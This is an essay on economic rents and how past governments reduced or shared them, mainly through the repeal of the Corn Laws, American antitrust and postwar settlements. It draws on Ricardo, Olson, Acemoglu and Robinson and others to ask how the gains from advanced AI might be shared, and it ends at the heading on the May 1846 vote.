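# How protected economic rents were broken up in the past, and what that suggests for sharing the gains from advanced AI

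## What an economic rent is, and the three episodes in brief

An economic rent is income above the minimum needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use. A surgeon who would do the same job for £100,000 a year and earns £160,000 collects a rent of £60,000. The term is neutral. Laws protect many rents by keeping out rivals or cheap imports, and governments have occasionally cut protected rents on a large scale. Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, in 1846. The United States prosecuted and broke up several trusts, the large industrial combinations of the years around 1900. After the Second World War, a number of industrial countries taxed, bargained over or redistributed incomes that owners had previously kept. These episodes matter now because the companies that train leading AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, may come to earn very large rents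 for a small number of owners.

Economists argued over the definition of economic rent for much of the twentieth century. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2020), in *Taxation of Economic Rents*, report that public economics settled on a payment beyond the minimum needed to have a thing supplied. They widen this definition to cover buyers as well as sellers, so an employer earns a rent if it pays less than it would be willing to pay because workers in the town have nowhere else to go. The French economist Thomas Piketty uses the word for any income that comes from owning something rather than from working, which includes all the interest on a savings account. Most of that interest is not rent in the narrower sense, because without it the saver might spend the money.

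### Ricardo's good and poor land

The classic case is farmland. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist Ricardo supposed three grades of land that return 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter was eight bushels) from the same outlay of capital and labour. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it, and the farmer keeps all 100 quarters. Then the population grows and some farmers have to take the second grade. A farmer is now equally well off using grade 2 rent-free or paying 10 quarters for grade 1, so competition among farmers raises the rent paid to the owner of grade 1 to 10 quarters. When farmers start using the third grade, the same reasoning puts a rent of 10 on grade 2 and raises the rent on grade 1 to 20.

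| Land in use | Farmer keeps | Rent on grade 1 | Rent on grade 2 | Rent on grade 3 | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 only | 100 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Grades 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | – | 10 |
| Grades 1, 2 and 3 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The owner of grade 1 land has done nothing between the top row and the bottom row. The argument also holds without new land. If the first £1,000 spent on a farm yields 100 quarters and a second £1,000 yields only 85, the landlord can ask for the 15-quarter difference when the lease runs out.

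Ricardo concluded from this that high rents do not make corn expensive. The price has to cover the cost of growing corn on the worst land in use, which earns no rent. If every landlord gave up his rents, bread would cost the same and some farmers would be richer. Rents fall when the country can do without its worst land. Ricardo worked this out for better farming methods. Once grade 3 drops out of use, grade 2 earns no rent and the rent on grade 1 falls from 20 quarters to 10. Imported grain has the same effect, and Ricardo observed that rent rises slowly in countries that restrict imports least. On his figures, a law that keeps foreign grain out and grade 3 in use raises the landowners' total rent from 10 quarters to 30.

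### Ordinary profit, quasi-rent and monopoly profit

Ricardo separated rent from the return on money a landlord had invested in the land. If two farms are equally fertile, the one with drains, hedges and good buildings lets for more, and the extra is profit on capital. Owners would take their capital elsewhere if it didn't earn an ordinary profit, so that profit is part of the "least" in the definition and is not rent.

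Many incomes fall between the two. The Cambridge economist Marshall explained them in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, with an example about imaginary meteorites. In one case, a few thousand stones harder than diamond fall in one place, and nobody can ever find another. The owners' earnings depend only on demand and are pure rent. A tax on the stones falls wholly on the owners, because it can't reduce the number of stones. In the other case, the stones are brittle and anyone can dig up more at a steady cost. Their price stays close to that cost, the owners earn ordinary interest, and they pass a tax on to their customers.

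Equipment lies somewhere along this line. Once a printing press is built, its earnings depend on demand and may be far more or far less than it cost, until it wears out or other printers install new ones. Marshall called such income quasi-rent. A tax on presses at first only takes money from their owners, because nobody scraps a working press to avoid it. But as the old presses wear out, printers buy fewer new ones, printing becomes more expensive, and customers end up paying the tax.

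An innovator's temporary reward works the same way. A firm with a new product earns more than ordinary profit until imitators catch up, and a patent lengthens the wait. Furman and Orszag (2015), in *A Firm-Level Perspective on the Role of Rents*, point out that a patent holder would sell the finished invention for much less, yet might never have made it without the prospect of the higher price. So the size of the rent depends on when one measures it. After the invention, nearly all income above the cost of production counts as rent, whereas beforehand part of the expected income pays for the research and the risk that it fails. Schwerhoff and colleagues treat only the income beyond that as excessive, for instance when a patent lasts longer than the inventor needed to justify the work. The same difficulty will come up with AI developers, who spend heavily on training a model before anyone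 pays to use it.

Monopoly profit is also an economic rent, since the firm would go on producing for less, but it comes from restricting supply. Take a product that costs £8 a unit to make, ordinary profit included. Under competition it sells for £8 and buyers take 1,200 units. A lone seller makes the most profit by charging £14 and selling 600, for a gain of £3,600. The 600 missing units were worth more than £8 each to somebody, and if demand falls evenly as the price rises, buyers lose a further £1,800 that nobody receives. There is no such loss when the owner of good land charges as much as tenants will pay and all the land stays in use. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar loss when they model a single AI producer, which charges more, so that fewer firms adopt the technology and there is less to share out.

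### Rents that come from policy and rents that come from technology

A protective policy is a law, tariff, licence, exclusive right or pattern of non-enforcement that keeps a rent in place. Non-enforcement counts because a government can create a rent by doing nothing. Schwerhoff and colleagues treat a state that could act against a dominant firm but doesn't as an accomplice in the firm's rent.

A policy-made rent is one that would shrink if the protective policy ended. Import licences are a clear example, because without them anyone could import the goods and the extra margin would disappear. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, the trade economist Krueger estimated what licences were worth in Turkey in 1968, using figures for goods that made up about a tenth of the country's imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges,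 and their wholesale value was 3,568 million. Even if wholesalers needed a mark-up of half the cost after duties and charges, 1,404 million lira remained, which Krueger attributed to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, that came to about 15 percent of national product. For India in 1964, she put rents of every kind at 7.3 percent of national income, with import licences the largest source. She called both estimates rough, but the rents would still be large even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

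A technology-made rent comes from scale, cost or know-how and would remain if the policy protecting it ended. A town's water company is the usual example. If the council abolished the company's exclusive franchise, the company might still have no competitor, because two sets of pipes cost more than one.

Most rents come partly from legal protection and partly from other causes. Furman and Orszag discuss house prices in New York and San Francisco, which far exceed the cost of building. Zoning rules that limit construction explain part of the gap, but many people have also been moving to such cities for other reasons, so looser rules would remove only some of the owners' gain. Similarly, of the 30 quarters Ricardo's landlords received, 20 depended on the law and 10 on the soil.

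### Ways to reduce or share a rent

| Way | What happens to the rent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End the protective policy | It shrinks and buyers pay less | Repeal of the Corn Laws, 1846 |
| Split the firm | It shrinks if the parts compete | Break-up of Standard Oil, 1911 |
| Force the firm to license its know-how, or cap its prices | It shrinks, though the firm stays whole | Settlement opening the Bell telephone system's patents, 1956 |
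| Tax it | Part goes to the state | Top American income tax rates above 90 percent in the 1950s |
| Give workers a larger part | Part goes into wages | General Motors' contract with the United Auto Workers, 1950 |
| Transfer ownership | New owners collect it | Japan's land reform, from 1946 |

Shrinking a rent and sharing it can conflict. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a study of the United Kingdom, argues that if rival AI models compete the rent away, customers gain and foreign owners take less, but the Treasury has no rent left to tax. It also shows that ordinary corporation tax would collect almost nothing from the AI rent, because companies would pay the rent out as a deductible licence fee.

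Schwerhoff and colleagues match the remedy to the source of the rent. They would use competition policy against market power and tax any remaining rent at up to 100 percent, provided the tax office can separate it from ordinary profit, which is a major condition. For a natural monopoly such as the water company, they recommend regulated prices, perhaps under public ownership. Land suits a tax because no policy can make more of it. They want the state to set innovators' rewards at the right level rather than abolish them.

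Some workers already share in their employers' rents through their wages, without any law that mentions rents. Furman and Orszag note that a mid-level analyst may be equally productive anywhere but earns more at a company with high returns. How much workers get depends on bargaining power, meaning what each side can withhold. Ownership can also be transferred without nationalisation. One current proposal, universal basic capital, would give every citizen a stake in productive assets.

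### The three episodes

Parliament tightened the Corn Laws in 1815 by barring foreign wheat from the home market until the price reached 80 shillings a quarter. In 1828 it replaced the ban with duties that fell as the price rose. The laws benefited the owners of grain land, above all the aristocracy and gentry, because their tenants could afford higher rents while grain prices stayed high. The Act of 1846 lowered the duties in steps, leaving only a nominal shilling a quarter from 1849, but it took no land from the owners.

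American antitrust law began with the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlawed combinations in restraint of trade, but the federal government rarely used it against the big trusts until 1902. The Supreme Court dissolved a railway holding company, Northern Securities, in 1904, and in 1911 it ordered the break-up of American Tobacco and of Standard Oil, which refined most of the country's oil. Congress added the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. The trusts had benefited their promoters and shareholders, who lost unified control of their industries but kept their property. Standard Oil's shareholders, for example, received stock in each of the companies that replaced it.

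The settlements after the Second World War consisted of many separate measures. In the United States, the top rate of federal income tax was 91 percent for most of the 1950s, and about a third of employees outside farming belonged to unions. Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, the railways, electricity and gas, and compensated the owners. In Japan, under American occupation, the authorities broke up the family-controlled conglomerates and made landlords sell most of their rented land to the tenants. Shareholders, landlords and the highest earners bore the losses, which ranged from part of their income to the assets themselves.

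### The question about AI, and the evidence that could answer it

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why the gains from AI might go to few people. Everyone has one brain to work with, so income from labour is spread fairly widely, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and be inherited. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If AI takes over work that people now do for pay, the distribution of income moves towards that of share ownership.

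The conditions that made redistribution possible in 1846, around 1911 and after 1945 may not all hold for AI, partly because the kind of rent may differ. In 1846 Parliament could vote to end the landowners' protection because that protection was created by law. If AI developers' rents rest mainly on the cost and scale of training, repealing a law will not remove them, and the taxes, wage bargains and transfers of the 1940s are the closer precedent.

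No single type of evidence can settle this. Division lists show how each member of Parliament voted, but historians have to infer why. Share prices reflect what investors expected a lawsuit to cost, which may differ from the actual cost. Tax and wage series can date a fall in top incomes to within a year or two, but much else was changing in the 1940s, which makes the cause hard to identify. An economic model can isolate one cause, but only under assumptions the modeller chooses.

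This report includes all three episodes because the rent fell, and choosing cases by their outcome can also mislead badly, as Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil had noticed that the governments there kept unions weak, and many concluded that weak unions help growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on the repression of labour and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries, but only 7 percent across the developing world, where the relationship was slightly negative because many stagnant countries had also repressed their unions.

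So if a crisis preceded all three episodes, that alone proves little. Other crises have left rents intact, and some successful campaigns were later reversed. Britain enacted new duties on land values in 1910 after a bitter fight and repealed them in 1920, when Lloyd George, the chancellor who had introduced them, was prime minister. Critics can also misuse the charge of selection bias. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies, describes disputes that went wrong because people disagreed about which outcome they were explaining and what to compare it with. The three episodes also include some failures. The House of Commons voted down repeal of the Corn Laws several times before 1846, some trusts never faced a lawsuit, and countries that came out of the same war taxed their rich at very different rates.

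## Theories of why protected incomes last and when they fall

Far more people in Britain bought bread than owned grain land, yet the Corn Laws lasted for three decades, partly because most of the buyers could not vote. But tariffs that cost the majority money also last in democracies. The American economist Olson (1965) gave a general explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that even rational people who want the same thing may not act together to get it, because a member of the group who does nothing still benefits if the others succeed.

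### A duty that costs each buyer 50 pence

Suppose a duty moves £10 million a year from 20 million buyers to 5,000 owners of protected land. Each buyer loses 50 pence and the average owner gains £2,000. Under Olson's rule, a member keeps only a fraction F of whatever a campaign wins for the group, so giving another pound is worthwhile only if it wins the group at least 1/F pounds.

| Who decides | Share of the group's gain (F) | What another £1 must win for the group |
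|---|---|---|
| All the owners acting as one | 1 | £1 |
| An owner with 1 percent of the protected land | 1/100 | £100 |
| The average owner | 1/5,000 | £5,000 |
| A buyer | 1/20,000,000 | £20 million |

The duty costs buyers £10 million a year, or 50p each, so a buyer who gives a pound to a campaign against it cannot recover that pound within the year. A rational buyer therefore spends nothing on politics, although a penny from every buyer would raise £200,000.

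Suppose the lobby needed to keep the duty costs £60,000 a year. The owner with 1 percent of the land gains £100,000 from the duty and would pay the whole bill alone if necessary. If all 5,000 owners had equal estates, each would gain only £2,000 and none would pay the bill alone. Inequality within a group can therefore help it organize, as small numbers do. When a large owner pays, the others contribute little or nothing, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, and the lobby ends up smaller than the owners would choose if they acted together.

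Olson concluded that large groups organise only under compulsion or when members get something that outsiders can't have. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors help with malpractice suits and a journal they wanted to read, and its political strength was a by-product. Industries rarely need these incentives because their associations are often small. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a large group and so hard to organise, which is why Olson expected an industry to be much better at winning its own tariff than business in general is at deciding national questions. Voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the return, so unorganised buyers may vote against a duty once a party has made it an election issue. Some large groups do organise, as the Anti-Corn Law League did in the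 1840s.

### Why the beneficiaries don't get everything they want

If only the owners lobby, it isn't obvious why the duty stops at £10 million. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, but that a favour loses political value when too many people share it. Five million owners sharing the same £10 million would get £2 each, and few would campaign for that. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and found that opposition also limits how much the winners receive, because it grows with the size of the transfer.

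Suppose a politician sets the price of the product in the earlier example, which costs £8 to make and which a monopolist would sell for £14. Raising the price from £8 to £9 gives the seller £1,100 and costs buyers £1,150. Raising it from £13 to £14 gives the seller only £100 more and costs buyers £650. A politician who wants the seller's support may well agree to the first increase, but the last one would anger buyers a lot while earning hardly any gratitude from the seller. So the price usually ends up somewhere between £8 and £14.

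Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, focused on the deadweight cost, the part of the buyers' loss that nobody receives, which is £50 for the first increase and £550 for the last. Becker argued that a higher deadweight cost weakens the pressure from those who gain, because they get less for each pound taken, and strengthens the pressure from those who pay. A wasteful protective policy should therefore be easier to end than one that simply moves money. Ando, in *Do interest groups compete?*, tested the theory on lobbying over additions to the American list of endangered species. The groups responded to costs and benefits, but the results did not support the idea that they also adjusted their pressure to what the other side was doing.

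### A reform that most people would like afterwards

A rent can survive even if nobody lobbies and everybody votes. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) attributes this to voters' uncertainty about their own prospects. Suppose 40 of 100 voters work in an export industry and 60 in an industry protected by a tariff. If the government ended the tariff, each export worker would gain £20. In the protected industry, 20 people would find better work and gain £20 each, while the other 40 would lose £20 each. So 60 people would gain and 40 would lose, and the country would be £400 richer.

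But nobody in the protected industry knows who the 20 winners will be. Each person has a one in three chance of gaining £20 and a two in three chance of losing £20, which is an expected loss of £6.67. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 votes to 40. This happens even though the voters are not risk-averse and all know that a majority would gain.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them later oppose. If 90 of the 100 voters are in the protected industry, and 20 of them would gain £30 while 70 would lose £6.70, each expects to gain about £1.50 as long as nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. Everyone votes for the reform. After it takes effect, the 70 losers know who they are and can vote to restore the tariff. If voters reject a reform, they never learn who would have gained or lost, so they have no reason to change their minds. Over time,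 this favours the existing policy. A 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* pointed to an opposing effect, in which people move into the activities a reform makes profitable and then vote to keep it.

Fernandez and Rodrik observed that businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its strongest defenders. They added that large trade reforms have nearly always come with a change of regime or an economic crisis.

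### Giving way under threat

The best-known theory of why a powerful group gives something up comes from a study of voting rights. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why the rich men who controlled European parliaments in the nineteenth century let poorer men vote, even though this would probably raise their own taxes. An elite gains by conceding when the concession costs less than the loss it would suffer in an upheaval multiplied by the chance of an upheaval if it refuses. For example, an elite with an income of £100 million a year should give up £15 million of it if it thinks refusing carries more than a 15 percent chance of losing everything.

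Acemoglu and Robinson's model is simpler and harsher. The poor revolt whenever revolt would leave them better off, revolts always succeed, and the elite then loses everything. The elite will therefore make any concession that prevents a revolt, but it can't easily make promises that the poor will believe.

Some invented figures show why. A poor household earns £10,000 a year. The highest tax the rich can't escape would raise this to £12,500. A revolt would bring only £12,000 a year from then on, because the fighting would destroy much of the property the rebels seized. The household values a pound next year at 90 pence now. The poor can revolt only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and in calm years the rich have no reason to keep paying.

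If the threat of revolt comes one year in five, the elite's offer to pay when threatened is worth the same to a poor household as a steady £10,700 a year. That is less than the £12,000 it would get by revolting, so it revolts even though the elite is paying the maximum today. The right to vote is worth £12,500 a year, because the poor are the majority and can set the tax every year, so the household accepts it and doesn't revolt. If the threat comes nine years in ten, the offer to pay is worth almost £12,300 a year, so the household accepts it and the elite keeps its power.

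A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this explained why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state while its elite kept control, whereas Britain and France extended the vote. The exact boundary between the two outcomes is uncertain. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the proposition that defines it, and Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020) commented on the correction in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*.

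The same reasoning applies to a protected rent. Owners may stop a payment they made during a crisis once the crisis ends, so challengers have reason to hold out for something that lasts, such as union recognition or a share of ownership. However, the model leaves out Olson's problem. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rebels can deny the spoils to anyone who didn't take part, and they set aside the possibility that each person will wait for others to act first. Large groups often can't exclude people who didn't take part or get their members to act without waiting for each other.

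### When the elite splits

Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) offers a reason why an elite might share power without being threatened. Politicians can spend public money on things that benefit everyone, such as sewers, or on favours for particular voters. They prefer favours because they can aim them at swing voters, who might support either side, so the rest of the elite gets little from having the vote.

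Suppose that 90 rich men have the vote, 30 of them swing voters, and the government has £900 to spend. It can give each swing voter favours worth £30 or build sewers worth £8 to every inhabitant. Politicians choose the favours, and the other 60 voters get nothing. If 900 more people get the vote, 300 of them swing voters, the same money comes to less than £3 per swing voter, so the sewers win more votes. The 60 who got nothing before would now get the sewers, so they gain by voting to let the others in.

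Lizzeri and Persico thought the growth of British cities had this effect, because epidemics made clean water valuable to rich and poor alike. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years. Between 1790 and 1890 total government spending, excluding wars, did not grow as a share of the economy, but local government's share of that spending rose from 17 to 41 percent. Much of the increase went on sewers, water and paved roads. Lizzeri and Persico accepted that fear of revolution may also have played a part.

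Their argument also helps explain why some protective policies ended. Landowners, shareholders or companies may look like one group because the same law protects them all, but a few may get most of the money. The others may support reform if they want something else more, even if nobody threatens them.

### Buying off the losers

If a rent is wasteful, the people who pay for it could in principle buy it out. In the monopoly example, the seller gains £3,600 and the buyers lose £5,400, so both sides would be better off if the buyers paid the seller any amount between those two sums to lower the price to £8. With a duty that wastes nothing, the buyers' loss equals the owners' gain, so no such bargain exists. Even then, owners who expect to lose may settle for part of the value. An owner who sees an even chance of losing £3,600 might accept £1,800.

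Such deals are rare because buyers have to organise to pay, and owners have to believe that they will be paid. Fernandez and Rodrik pointed out that the majority may break its promise to compensate the losers once a reform has passed. Owners therefore distrust voters, much as the poor distrust the rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave that year's economics prize to Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson, said a key implication of their work was that societies sometimes end up with institutions that are inefficient for society as a whole. A promise of compensation is easier to believe if owners get the compensation in advance or in a form that later governments can't easily withdraw, such as bonds or shares.

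### Six conditions

These theories suggest six conditions that make a rent more likely to fall. The first is *organised challengers*, because Olson's buyers do nothing until somebody organises them. The second, *crisis*, corresponds to the years in which Acemoglu and Robinson's poor are able to revolt, and the third, *bargaining power*, is what the poor could then take or refuse to give. The fourth is a *working instrument*, which matters because taxes are limited in the same model. If the rich can easily move their wealth out of the tax office's reach, a concession is worth little, and even the vote may not prevent a revolt. The last two are *divided beneficiaries*, from Lizzeri and Persico, and *compensation*, from the bargain just described.

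| Condition | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Organised challengers | Groups that want to end or share the rent have members, money and leaders | The rent fell although nobody outside government had organised against it |
| Divided beneficiaries | Some of those who gain from the protective policy no longer defend it | The rent fell while its beneficiaries voted and spent as one bloc to keep it |
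| Crisis | A war, famine, slump or wave of unrest makes it costly to leave things as they are | The rent fell in a calm period, or similar crises usually left such rents alone |
| Working instrument | A court, agency, tax office or statute can take or spread the rent in practice | The rent fell just as far where nobody could enforce the change |
| Bargaining power | Challengers can withhold votes, labour, soldiers or taxes that others need | People with nothing to withhold won as much as people with a great deal |
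| Compensation | Beneficiaries receive payment or favours so that they accept the loss | Beneficiaries who received nothing resisted no harder than those who were paid |

No theory requires all six conditions. In Lizzeri and Persico's theory, the elite shares power without a crisis, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's, it gives way without being split. The trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey are evidence that organised challengers are not strictly required, since governments imposed the reforms on reluctant businesses. Bargaining power may change the most in future, because workers would have much less to withhold if AI did most of the paid work.

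### Whether the theories could be wrong

The main objection to these models is that they can fit almost any outcome after the event. They can explain a rent's survival by saying that its owners were few and well organised, and its fall by saying that the challengers grew stronger or the owners quarrelled. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a country whose elite never shared power may have faced hardly any unrest or a great deal of it. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the American legal scholar Posner (1974) thought the economists' approach the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research that supposedly backed it.

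Scholars disagree about why Britain passed the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to much of the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread Grey and made other errors with the evidence. Lizzeri and Persico explain the Act by the benefits that part of the elite expected from it.

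Defenders of the models can answer that the models make different predictions about other facts. If the elite was buying off the poor in 1832, public spending on the poor should have risen soon afterwards. Spending on poor relief fell instead, which favours Lizzeri and Persico, though unions gained legal rights after 1867 and taxes on the rich rose later in the century. The statistical study *Conquered or Granted?* compares extensions of the vote throughout the world since representative government began, and it favours Acemoglu and Robinson. It finds that extensions to poorer classes were responses to revolutionary threats, whereas women seem to have gained the vote because parties hoped this would help them win elections. Ando's result also shows that a specific prediction can fail.

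This reply is only partly convincing. It works for predictions that somebody wrote down before looking at the evidence, which is the purpose of the last column in the table. But with six conditions and only three episodes, counting which conditions were present can't show which ones mattered. Evidence from inside each episode is more useful, such as which landowners changed their votes, in what month, and what they got in return.

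## Votes and campaign records: how the Corn Laws were repealed

In 1844 Conservatives in the House of Commons voted 308 to 1 against a motion to consider repealing the Corn Laws. In 1846, in the same Parliament, 114 Conservatives voted for repeal. As Irwin (1989) points out in *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws*, one in three had followed the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, against the rest of the party. Historians can study this change closely because the voting lists survive, along with Peel's speeches and papers and many of the campaigners' records.

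### From the ban of 1815 to the fall of Peel

The law of 1815 was unpopular from the start. A London crowd attacked the houses of its supporters, and infantry and cavalry surrounded Parliament during the debates (Pickering and Tyrrell, *The People's Bread*, 2000). Under the sliding scale that replaced the ban in 1828, importers paid the duty only when they released grain for sale, so they kept it in warehouses and waited for the price to rise and the duty to fall. The scale could also shut out foreign wheat almost completely. Weatherup, in *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws*, reports imports of 166,128 quarters in 1832 but only 2,428 in 1834 to 1836 combined.

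The Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of voters from about 400,000 to 650,000 and gave Manchester and other industrial towns their first members of Parliament. It also gave more seats to the counties, where landowners had the most influence. In the 1841 election the Conservatives won 184 of the 255 county seats but only 70 of the 198 seats in large boroughs (Peplow 2014, *The 1846 Repeal of the Corn Laws*). Many of the rural winners had pledged to keep the Corn Laws.

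Peel, the new prime minister, had deliberately avoided making that pledge himself. In 1842 he cut the duties on grain by more than half, lowered the duties on about 750 other articles, and brought back income tax at roughly 3 percent to replace the lost revenue. Landowners thought he had gone too far. In Manchester, a Protestant minister named Massie burned a copy of the bill with a gas light, and the audience trampled on the ashes.

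In October 1845 the government began to receive reports that the potato crop had failed in Ireland, where millions lived on potatoes. Peel proposed to suspend the duties on grain, and his Cabinet split. He resigned, but the Whigs, the main opposition party, could not form a government, so he returned within weeks and announced his plan for repeal on 27 January 1846. The Commons passed the bill on 15 May and the House of Lords on 25 June. West (2025) recounts in *Why Disraeli deserved political oblivion for splitting Peel's Conservatives* that on the same night protectionist Conservatives, Whigs, Radicals and Irish members combined to defeat the government's bill for emergency powers in Ireland. Peel resigned, and the Conservatives did not regain secure power until 1874.

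### The Anti-Corn Law League

Accounts give three different founding dates for the Anti-Corn Law League. Weatherup dates it to 1836, Gaunt, in an introduction to one of Peel's speeches, to 1838, and Pickering and Tyrrell to 1839. According to the Liberal Democrat History Group, opponents of the Corn Laws formed an association in London in 1836 and another in Manchester in the autumn of 1838, and a conference followed in March 1839. The national League dates from 1839, and the Manchester association continued alongside it in the same building.

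The League's supporters came mainly from commerce and manufacturing. Brack (2014), in *The Repeal of the Corn Laws*, says they wanted open export markets and cheap labour, and expected cheap food to lower wages. They also thought that foreigners who sold grain to Britain would have the money to buy British cloth. Richard Cobden, the League's best-known leader, admitted that most of them had entered the struggle believing they had "some distinct class interest in the question".

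As Olson's theory would predict, most of the campaign's money came from textile manufacturers in Lancashire, who lived near each other, and not from the people who bought bread. A donation of £50, more than many labourers earned in a year, bought a place on the League's council. The council had about 500 members by 1846, though usually only seven or eight came to its daily meetings. Ten men, all from Lancashire, gave more than £1,000 each, another twenty gave £500 each, and 49 gave between £200 and £500, so these 79 donors provided at least £29,800.

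The League spent about £25,000 between 1839 and the end of 1842, £50,000 in 1843, and about £100,000 in each of 1844 and 1845. It then began raising a £250,000 fund and had collected only part of it when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws. The money paid for printing and for as many as fifteen travelling lecturers, who gave about 800 lectures in 1840. In the year to September 1843 the League sent out more than nine million items, weighing about 100 tons. Its staff made up packets of tracts for half a million voters, and volunteers and paid distributors delivered many of them door to door.

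Between 1839 and 1843 campaigners presented 16,351 petitions for repeal, with more than a million signatures in an average session, but the House of Commons voted down the annual motion for repeal every time. So the Anti-Corn Law League turned to elections. It fought nearly twenty by-elections between 1841 and 1846 and won about six. It also challenged the right of more than 13,000 people to vote in fourteen constituencies. The Conservatives won 27 of the 30 seats there in 1841 and 20 in 1847, but that was roughly the number they had won in 1837.

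The League used an old rule that gave a county vote to anyone who owned freehold property worth 40 shillings a year. Supporters bought buildings and divided the ownership among as many people as the rule allowed. In Hanley, Staffordshire, fifty men bought one property and each claimed a vote for his fiftieth share. The League's president told a parliamentary inquiry that people had spent about £500,000 in a year on buying votes this way. But the number of voters in the counties Pickering and Tyrrell examined rose by only about 12,000.

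Pickering and Tyrrell conclude that the League's electoral campaign mattered more for the alarm it caused than for the seats it won. A study of local newspapers, cited by Peplow, found that the League made Liberal members more likely to vote for free trade but had almost no effect on Conservatives. The League therefore cannot have directly won the Conservative votes that repeal needed, though it may still have influenced Peel.

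### Why landowners and farmers organised badly

Landowners had more at stake than anyone else, and many of them sat in Parliament. But they didn't form a national organisation, the Central Agricultural Protection Society, until 1844, five years after the League was founded. The society, known as the Anti-League, had a weak central committee that depended on its local branches, and few Conservative MPs helped it. The Victorian Web describes it as a movement of farmers, mostly tenants, led by the Dukes of Buckingham and Richmond.

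Landowners and their tenant farmers had different interests. On Ricardo's reasoning, high grain prices benefit a tenant only until the lease runs out and the landlord raises the rent. But if the price falls in the middle of a lease, the tenant still owes the old rent and takes the loss first. So farmers had good reason to fear repeal, even though the Corn Laws gave them little lasting benefit. Landowners were reluctant to stir up people who had no vote, in case they went on to ask for one, a worry the League did not share. Having just won an election with Peel as their leader, landowners also probably saw little need for a lobby.

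The Protectionists became far more effective once Peel had announced repeal. Lord George Bentinck, who had rarely spoken in the Commons and spent much of his time at his racing stables, came to lead a Protectionist group with its own offices. Protectionist candidates won 16 of the 24 by-elections between January and May 1846, and a society in Northamptonshire sent a deputation to tell its MP to resign if he disagreed with it on the Corn Laws. By then it was too late to stop the bill, because the next general election was not due until 1848 and Peel already had enough votes in the existing House.

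### What Peel offered the landowners

Peel avoided calling his offer to the landowners compensation. He told the Commons he was adding "other provisions, calculated, I will not say to give compensation", but to advance the interests of those who would lose protection. The terms are in Hansard's record of the debate, *Commercial Policy—Customs—Corn Laws*.

The most valuable provision may have been the delay before the final cut. Peel proposed cutting the duty on wheat immediately from 16 shillings a quarter to 4 shillings at the prices of the day, but delaying the final cut until 1 February 1849. He said this would let farmers adjust, and later admitted that gradual repeal was also less likely to fail in Parliament. Farmers got much less time than he had promised, because the government suspended the duties in January 1847.

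Peel also offered state loans for draining land. Many estates were entailed, so the holder had to pass them on to an heir and could not freely borrow against them. He often needed an expensive court case before he could improve the land. Under Peel's scheme the owner paid for a survey, obtained a certificate from the Enclosure Commissioners, and received a loan that ranked ahead of nearly all other debts on the land. He had to repay it in full with interest, and Peel insisted that the public should lose nothing. The benefit was easier and perhaps cheaper credit. If an owner would have paid a private lender 5 percent and the state charged 3.5 percent, he saved £15 a year on every £1,000.

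The rest of the package dealt with local costs. Parishes paid for their roads through a rate, a local tax on property, and 16,000 authorities maintained them. Peel wanted to merge these authorities into about 600 districts with professional surveyors. He quoted a report from the north of England, where such a merger had cut the rate from between 6 and 9 pence per pound of rental value to between 1½ and 3 pence. That saved about 1 to 3 percent of the rent.

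Peel also proposed to change the law on poor relief. When a factory closed, a town could send an unemployed worker back to the village he had come from, and the village had to support him. Peel wanted to stop towns from removing anyone who had lived there for five years. This would have moved part of the cost of industrial slumps from landowners and other rural ratepayers to the towns, where some of the League's supporters would have had to pay it. But he refused to make any major change to how local rates were assessed, although landowners had long complained about them.

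It is difficult to tell whether the package changed any votes. Two-thirds of the Conservatives who voted still opposed the bill. Peel offered everyone the same terms, so there is no group of landowners without compensation to use as a comparison. A modest package may have been enough for some, since *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev, 2021) estimates that landowners' loss was fairly small.

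### The vote of May 1846

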